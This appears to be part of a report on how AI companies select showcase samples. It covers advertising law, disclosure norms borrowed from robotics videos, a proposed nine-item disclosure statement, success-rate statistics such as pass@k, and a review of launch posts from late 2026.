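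Regulators and prosecutors have applied the same law to false claims about AI. In March 2024 the investment adviser Delphia paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges that it had advertised AI predictions based on its clients' data when it could not make them. In April 2025 the SEC and the Justice Department charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. According to prosecutors, Saniger raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines completed them by hand. If this is true, an investor who tried the app would have seen real purchases go through without learning whether AI or a person had made them.

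### Papers, staff posts and unrepresentative samples

Research papers mostly fall outside advertising law. The FTC (2016) limited its policy on disguised adverts to "commercial speech the Commission has authority to regulate". To decide whether something is commercial speech, American courts consider whether it is an advert, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A paper about a model that nobody can buy would be hard to treat as an advert, however carefully its authors picked the samples. If a company later copies those samples onto a sales page, they become part of an advert.

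Posts by staff are not exempt from advertising law either, but many are difficult to challenge under it. The FTC treats an employee's praise for the employer's product as an endorsement and expects the employee to disclose the connection. But Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems did not offer anything for sale. To call it deceptive under Section 5, the FTC would have to show that it was likely to affect someone's decision about a product, perhaps whether to subscribe to ChatGPT.

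The largest gap in the law concerns samples that are genuine but unrepresentative. In its 1983 statement, the FTC wrote that a literally true advert can still deceive by omission if it creates a reasonable but mistaken belief. It also wrote that leaving out information that would help consumers is not always deceptive. A case against a showcase would therefore depend on whether reasonable viewers believed the samples were typical. The better known cherry-picking becomes, the easier it is for a company to argue that no reasonable viewer was misled.

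The FTC has dealt with similar problems in other industries. In 1970 Campbell Soup accepted an order over adverts in which marbles at the bottom of the bowl held the vegetables up where viewers could see them. The soup and vegetables were real, but the bowl looked fuller than a customer's would. The adverts relied on a hidden arrangement, though, rather than just the choice of the best bowl.

The agency's guides on endorsements address selection more directly. If a weight-loss advert shows a customer who lost an exceptional amount of weight, viewers are likely to take the result as typical. Since 2009 the guides have advised sellers who cannot show that such a result is typical to state clearly what customers can generally expect, and have warned that "results not typical" is usually not enough. An AI company could do the equivalent by publishing its model's ordinary success rate beside its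 best outputs. But the guides cover testimonials, and a company showing its own model's outputs is not quoting a customer.

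## What a paper, launch post or demo should disclose

Advertising law seldom requires a company to explain how it chose genuine samples, so readers depend mostly on what the makers volunteer. Machine-learning researchers have several lists of what a paper should report, but these focus on data, methods and test scores. The closest thing to a rule for showcases comes from robotics, where some researchers label their videos with how much the robot did by itself.

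### What existing norms ask for

The best-known format for describing a model is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Developers use this short document to set out a model's intended uses, training and test data, measured performance and known limits. It has no heading for sample outputs, so a company can publish a complete model card without disclosing that each picture it shows alongside took 500 tries.

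NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to attach a checklist to every paper. The organizers reject papers that lack one without sending them to review. The checklist doesn't count towards the page limit, so disclosures there don't take space from the paper. None of its 16 questions is about choosing example outputs. Authors do have to state whether the claims in their introduction match their results, and under the guidance on computing they should say whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments did, for instance on failed runs. An author could reasonably count rejected samples as failed runs, but a reviewer couldn't insist on it.

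*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presents a checklist for scientists who use machine learning in their research. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on it, aiming to reduce failures of validity, reproducibility and generalizability. A cherry-picked sample also misleads people about generalizability, because they expect the next output to be as good. But the checklist covers scientific findings, such as a claim that a program can predict an illness, not launch posts.

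In 2012 the roboticist Travis Deyle proposed on the robotics blog Hizook that researchers label their robot videos in the corner of the picture, with words such as "Autonomous", "Under Teleoperation" (a person is steering the robot), "Scripted Motions" or "50 x Realtime". One example of a film that lacked this kind of disclosure showed small drones flying in formation. It didn't mention that the drones relied on a system of 20 cameras around the room to track their positions, which cost between $20,000 and $50,000.

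Another example was a robot that took 20 to 25 minutes to fold a towel, shown in a video that ran at 50 times normal speed. The title gave the speed, but CNET reported that the robot could fold "up to 25 towels per minute", at least 500 times the true rate. The speed-up alone can't explain the mistake, because each towel took about 24 to 30 seconds even in the video. CNET may have turned 25 minutes per towel into 25 towels per minute.

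Deyle rejected the usual places for such information because many people watch without sound, few outside universities read the paper, and a title or description can disappear when another website embeds the video. A commenter from Willow Garage, which made the towel-folding robot, said the company's rules required every frame to show the exact speed-up. In *Tips for Making a Good Robot Video*, the journalist Evan Ackerman likewise tells researchers to state on the video itself any help the robot receives. He also likes to see about 15 seconds of failures at the end, so that viewers don't think everything worked the first time.

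A label should cover every part of a video. In a Tesla film of its humanoid robot Optimus, the word "autonomous" was on screen most of the time but disappeared while the robot climbed stairs. Gizmodo inferred that a person was controlling the robot there, and Tesla didn't answer the site's questions. Viewers could easily miss the change because no other label replaced the word. Tesla also didn't disclose how many takes it needed. Viewers can't learn that from an "autonomous" label or a playback speed, since both could be accurate for a robot that succeeded once in 50 takes.

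### A short disclosure statement

A useful disclosure statement for AI samples would combine the robotics labels with the counts that OpenAI printed above its GPT-2 texts. Nine items cover the problems in this report's cases.

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name, date, settings and whether customers can use it | The public may get a different version, or nothing yet |
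| Exact prompt | Every word, picture and hidden instruction the model received | Hints make a task easier than it looks |
| Prompts tried | The number, including abandoned ones | A "first try" may follow 50 other prompts |
| Outputs per prompt | The number generated | One good output may be typical or very rare |
| Selection rule | Who or what chose, and by what standard | The best of ten and the first good one of ten suggest different success rates |
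| Edits and timing | Cuts, corrections, playback speed and the length of any waits removed | Viewers may credit the model with the editor's work |
| Human or tool help | Suggestions, retries, web searches and ranking programs | A user without that help may get worse results |
| Fact-checking | Who checked which statements, and against what | Fluent text can be false |
| Full set of outputs | A link to everything generated, good and bad | Readers can test the other answers |

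For a short generated article, the whole statement could take about 70 words: "We used the 3 March version of Model X, which is on sale now, at default settings. We tried six prompts, ten times each, and an editor chose the best of the 60 articles. The full prompt is below. We cut the article's last two sentences. The model had no web access, and nobody suggested changes. We checked both dates against the museum's website. All 60 articles are here."

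A video has little room for text, so its makers would have to choose what goes on screen. The total number of tries, the playback speed and any hidden hints belong there, because each changes what a viewer thinks the model did. The software settings can go on a linked page.

The link to the full set is the most useful item, because it lets outsiders judge the rejected outputs. Text is easy to host in full, since sixty articles of 300 words come to only 18,000 words. A company may have good reason to withhold some outputs, such as those that contain private information or dangerous instructions, but it can list each one with the reason, so that the published and withheld outputs add up to the stated total. Readers would still have to trust that the company hadn't deleted any outputs without listing them.

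### Numbers that can stand beside a sample

The simplest number to disclose is a success rate, the share of generated outputs that are good by a rule fixed in advance. Four good outputs out of 20 give a rate of 20%, but with so few tries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. The caption should therefore give the number of good outputs and the total, not just the percentage.

The person generating the samples also has to fix the number of attempts, n, in advance. If they stop at the first good output and report "one in N", they will overstate the success rate on average. When the true rate is 10%, rates reported this way average about 26%, because some people succeed on the first or second try and report 100% or 50%.

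People who plan to generate several outputs and keep one need a different number, called pass@k. It is the chance that at least one of k outputs is good. OpenAI's researchers popularized a way to estimate it in a 2021 paper on Codex, a model that wrote computer code:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible sets of k outputs that contain only bad ones. For n = 20 and c = 4, there are 16 bad outputs:

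- For k = 1, the fraction is 16/20, so pass@1 is 20%.
- For k = 5, there are 4,368 sets of five bad outputs among 15,504 possible sets. The fraction is 28%, so pass@5 is about 72%.

A caption could therefore read "4 of 20 good; about a 72% chance of a good one in five tries". The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, with the measured 20% as p, gives 67%. This method gives results that are too low on average when k is greater than 1, because underestimates of p lower the answer more than equal overestimates raise it. The estimator above avoids this because any five of the 20 outputs are a fair trial of five tries, and the formula averages over all such sets.

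Pass@k overstates how useful a model is to someone who needs every output to be good. If c of n outputs are good, the chance that k outputs drawn from them are all good is C(c, k)/C(n, k). Suppose 16 of 20 outputs are good. Only four are bad, so any five must include a good one, and pass@5 is 100%. The chance that all five are good is only 28%. Pass@5 is the relevant figure for a person who wants one picture for a poster, while the chance that all five are good matters more to a person who wants a program to answer customers unattended.

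Companies already publish both single-attempt and multiple-attempt success rates for some tests. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra*, for a model released in September 2026, reports both for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved 96% within four attempts. Sol must have failed some tasks nearly every time, so more attempts at those wouldn't have helped much. Readers couldn't have learned this from the single-attempt score or a hand-picked success.

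Search effort also matters when researchers compare models. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed that researchers who try different training settings report the expected best result for each amount of searching, instead of only the best result they found. They found published comparisons in which a different model would have won with a larger or smaller search. A launch post could apply the same idea to samples by printing a middling output, the best of five and the best of 50 for one prompt, so that readers could see how much the extra tries improved the result.

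### Applying the statement to past cases

The next table gives the items that would have exposed the main gap in each case, and where people could already find the information.

| Case | Items that would have exposed the gap | Already disclosed? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 samples | Prompts tried | No, though each sample had its number of tries |
| GPT-3 paper's poems | Prompts tried | Only as "a few" |
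| The *Guardian*'s GPT-3 essay | Edits, full set | Editing in a note at the end; the eight originals weren't published |
| Galactica's examples | Selection rule, full set | Average scores in the paper |
| Bard's telescope answer | Fact-checking | No |
| Bing's financial summary | Fact-checking | No, only a general warning about mistakes |
| Gemini hands-on video | Exact prompt, edits and timing, human help | Partly, on screen, in the description and in a developer post |
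| DALL·E panels | Outputs per prompt, selection rule | Yes, in the launch post |
| Sora's launch clips | Prompts tried, outputs per prompt | No |
| "Air Head" | Outputs per prompt, edits | Yes, in the filmmakers' later interview |
| Google's Gouda advert | Model version, exact prompt, fact-checking | No |
| Apple's Siri adverts | Model version, including availability | In small print on Apple's website |
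| GPT-5 and the Erdős problems | Tool help, fact-checking | A colleague's post called the problems "listed as open" |
| OpenAI's First Proof answers | Outputs per prompt, human help | Partly, as "a few attempts" and "limited human supervision" |

Google had already published most of the facts missing from the Gemini video, and only needed to put them where viewers would see them. The same is partly true of the *Guardian*'s essay. But nobody outside OpenAI could have worked out how many tries Sora's first clips took.

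The statement would not have exposed Bard's error unless someone checked the facts. But a truthful "facts checked: none" would have warned readers. Whoever prepared the clip might also have checked the answer to avoid the embarrassment of admitting that nobody had, since it was only one paragraph for children.

Checking can also fail, so the disclosure should name a source. Google defended the Gouda figure by pointing to websites that repeated it. If the advert had cited Cheese.com for a claim about world consumption, more viewers might have doubted it. Fact-checking a mathematical result also includes searching for earlier solutions, a step missing from the Erdős announcement.

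A dishonest company could lie in any of the nine items. But a false statement that a model wrote a text on a certain date is easier to disprove than a vague impression given by an advert. Employees who know the truth might also be less willing to sign the false statement.

### What launch posts disclosed in late 2026

The GPT-6 Astra post makes several disclosures, mostly in its footnotes. OpenAI wrote that the clips of the model using a computer were "edited excerpts" and that the times were those of the actual runs. That is better than the note on the Gemini video, in which Google admitted to cutting the waits but didn't give their length. No footnote gives the number of runs behind each clip or describes what the editors removed.

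The post also announces two results about gaps between prime numbers. The first is a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, where the previous record was 240. OpenAI linked to both proofs, along with checking materials and shortened versions of the model's reasoning, so a mathematician can judge the proofs. But the post says that Astra "helped establish" the first result, which doesn't make clear how much of the work was the model's and how much was done by people. The post also doesn't give the number of attempts.

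OpenAI was more thorough about test scores. For one coding test, it quoted in full the extra instructions given to Astra and said it hadn't tuned them for the test. These disclosures cover two of the nine items. It also disclosed that each score was the highest at any effort level, meaning the amount of computing the model may use for an answer. Readers should know about this mild form of best-of-n because a customer who uses a single setting throughout may not match all the published scores.

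The announcement did not include these details. OpenAI's post on its user forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, begins, "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you. Fast." It credits the MIT Media Laboratory for an old film clip but doesn't mention prompts, tries or edits. Readers had to follow a link to learn that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use and took about 40 minutes per task. That score includes partial credit.

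Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with a list of achievements, including three working electronic devices, solutions to two open problems about black holes, and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The list gives a time for the proof, 30 hours, but doesn't give the number of attempts for any of these. One success is enough to support each claim, so the missing numbers don't cast doubt on the achievements, but a laboratory that wants to repeat one can't tell whether to plan for one attempt or 20.

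Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives more detail about its scores. Notes below the table explain that the models ran at their highest available effort unless marked otherwise, and that Anthropic ran one robotics test itself. They also identify which results had safety restrictions switched on and caution that each company's scores on one cybersecurity test come from different tasks. Both companies documented their scores more carefully than their demonstrations, probably in part because rivals and customers argue over a percentage point on a test, while few people ask how many takes a clip needed.

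### Would anyone read it?

A longer disclosure statement could go unreported or unread, as shorter ones have. Several journalists copied GPT-2's unicorn story and left out the "10 tries" printed directly above it, and hardly anyone opened the description under the Gemini video.

Experiments on advertising suggest that a label's position affects how well it works. In *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans showed people an advert that looked like a news article. More people recognized it as an advert when the label was in the middle or at the bottom than when it was at the top, apparently because more of them looked at the label there. Readers may skip whatever is above a headline. A label giving the number of tries could work differently, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that the top of the page is best.

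Putting the label inside the picture or video solves part of the problem, because the label stays there when the file is copied. The label also needs to be easy to understand. Several commenters on Hizook objected that "External Camera Localization" would mean nothing to the general public. Something like "cameras in the room guide these drones" would be clearer and take up little more space. For text, a company could put the count in the sentence that introduces the sample, so that a journalist paraphrasing the sentence is more likely to keep it. Even if most viewers ignore the label, the few who read it can correct the others, as Olson did after reading Google's developer post.

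Prompts are harder to count than outputs, because a single number can't summarize a long search like the one Google's Parti researchers described. An employee may experiment with a model for weeks before writing a prompt that works on the first try.

The company could instead write its prompts before anyone has used the finished model, publish them, and run each one a fixed number of times. If it doesn't want to reveal the prompts early, it can post them in encrypted form, as the First Proof mathematicians did with their answers. If it doesn't choose its prompts in advance, it can count every related run in its logs, including those by people who weren't preparing the showcase. Even a rough figure such as "about 400 test runs over two weeks" would be far more informative than "first try".

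Companies can gain by hiding their success rates if buyers aren't suspicious enough of silence. Economists argue that if buyers assumed the worst about any company that hid its rate, the company with the best rate would publish it, the second best would follow to avoid being grouped with the rest, and soon only the worst would stay quiet. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin had people play a game in which one player could reveal or hide a number and the other had to guess it. Players tended to hide low numbers, and the guessers guessed too high because they didn't allow for this enough.

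People watching a showcase probably make a similar mistake, so a company that prints "best of 300" may look worse than a rival that prints nothing. OpenAI took that risk when it labeled its GPT-2 samples, but its Sora clips, five years later, had no such labels. A rule that applied to everyone would remove the disadvantage. NeurIPS can impose one on papers because researchers want to publish there. Nobody has the same power over launch posts, but news organizations could ask for the number of tries before they embed a clip, and large customers could ask before they buy.

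Deyle gave another reason for companies to be open. If drones learn to fly in formation without cameras in the room, people who saw the earlier film of drones that relied on them will think it has already been done. Google faced this problem when it released the kind of live conversation that its Gemini video had already appeared to show.

### Alternatives to a statement

A company has much less to disclose about selection if it draws prompts at random from a large set and prints the first output for each, as OpenAI's researchers did in the GPT-2 paper. Readers then get a fair picture of ordinary quality on that kind of prompt, though they may learn little about the model's best work. Random prompts also make dull advertisements, so few marketing departments will rely on them alone, but adding a row of random samples below the chosen ones would take little extra work.

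Taking prompts from the audience prevents a company from preparing them. When Altman did this for DALL·E 2, he could still pick which requests to answer and which pictures to post. Selecting requests at random and showing the first output for each would remove both choices. A live audience also sees the waits and failures, though a company can steer the audience towards tasks that the model handles well.

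Open access lets people choose their own prompts and count their own tries. Galactica's users exposed its invented references within two days. But access often comes after the publicity. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations first and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. In the comments on *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, one user complained that people with early access were filling Twitter with "cool projects", and another joked that it took 100,000 followers to join them. Until the wider release, most people saw only outputs that somebody else had picked. Open access is also a poor choice for a model whose misuse could do serious harm.

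Outside testers can use the same prompts on every model and publish all the results. The Markup did this with its 36 dance videos, and Adamczewski and Bloom did it with Erdős problems, using a model that OpenAI hadn't yet released. Companies can bias such tests by choosing friendly testers or controlling what testers may publish, so the testers should choose the tasks and keep the right to publish failures.

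Such a test can be simple. The programmer Simon Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. For OpenAI's November 2026 models, he compared 12 drawings by four models at three effort levels and linked to a larger grid (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). All 12 had a recognizable pelican and bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's most detailed drawing cost 89 cents, compared with 12 cents for its drawing two effort levels below, so readers can see what the extra money buys. Because there was only one drawing for each setting, some of the differences may be luck. Model makers also know about the pelican by now and could train for it. They couldn't train for a new prompt chosen at random on the day.
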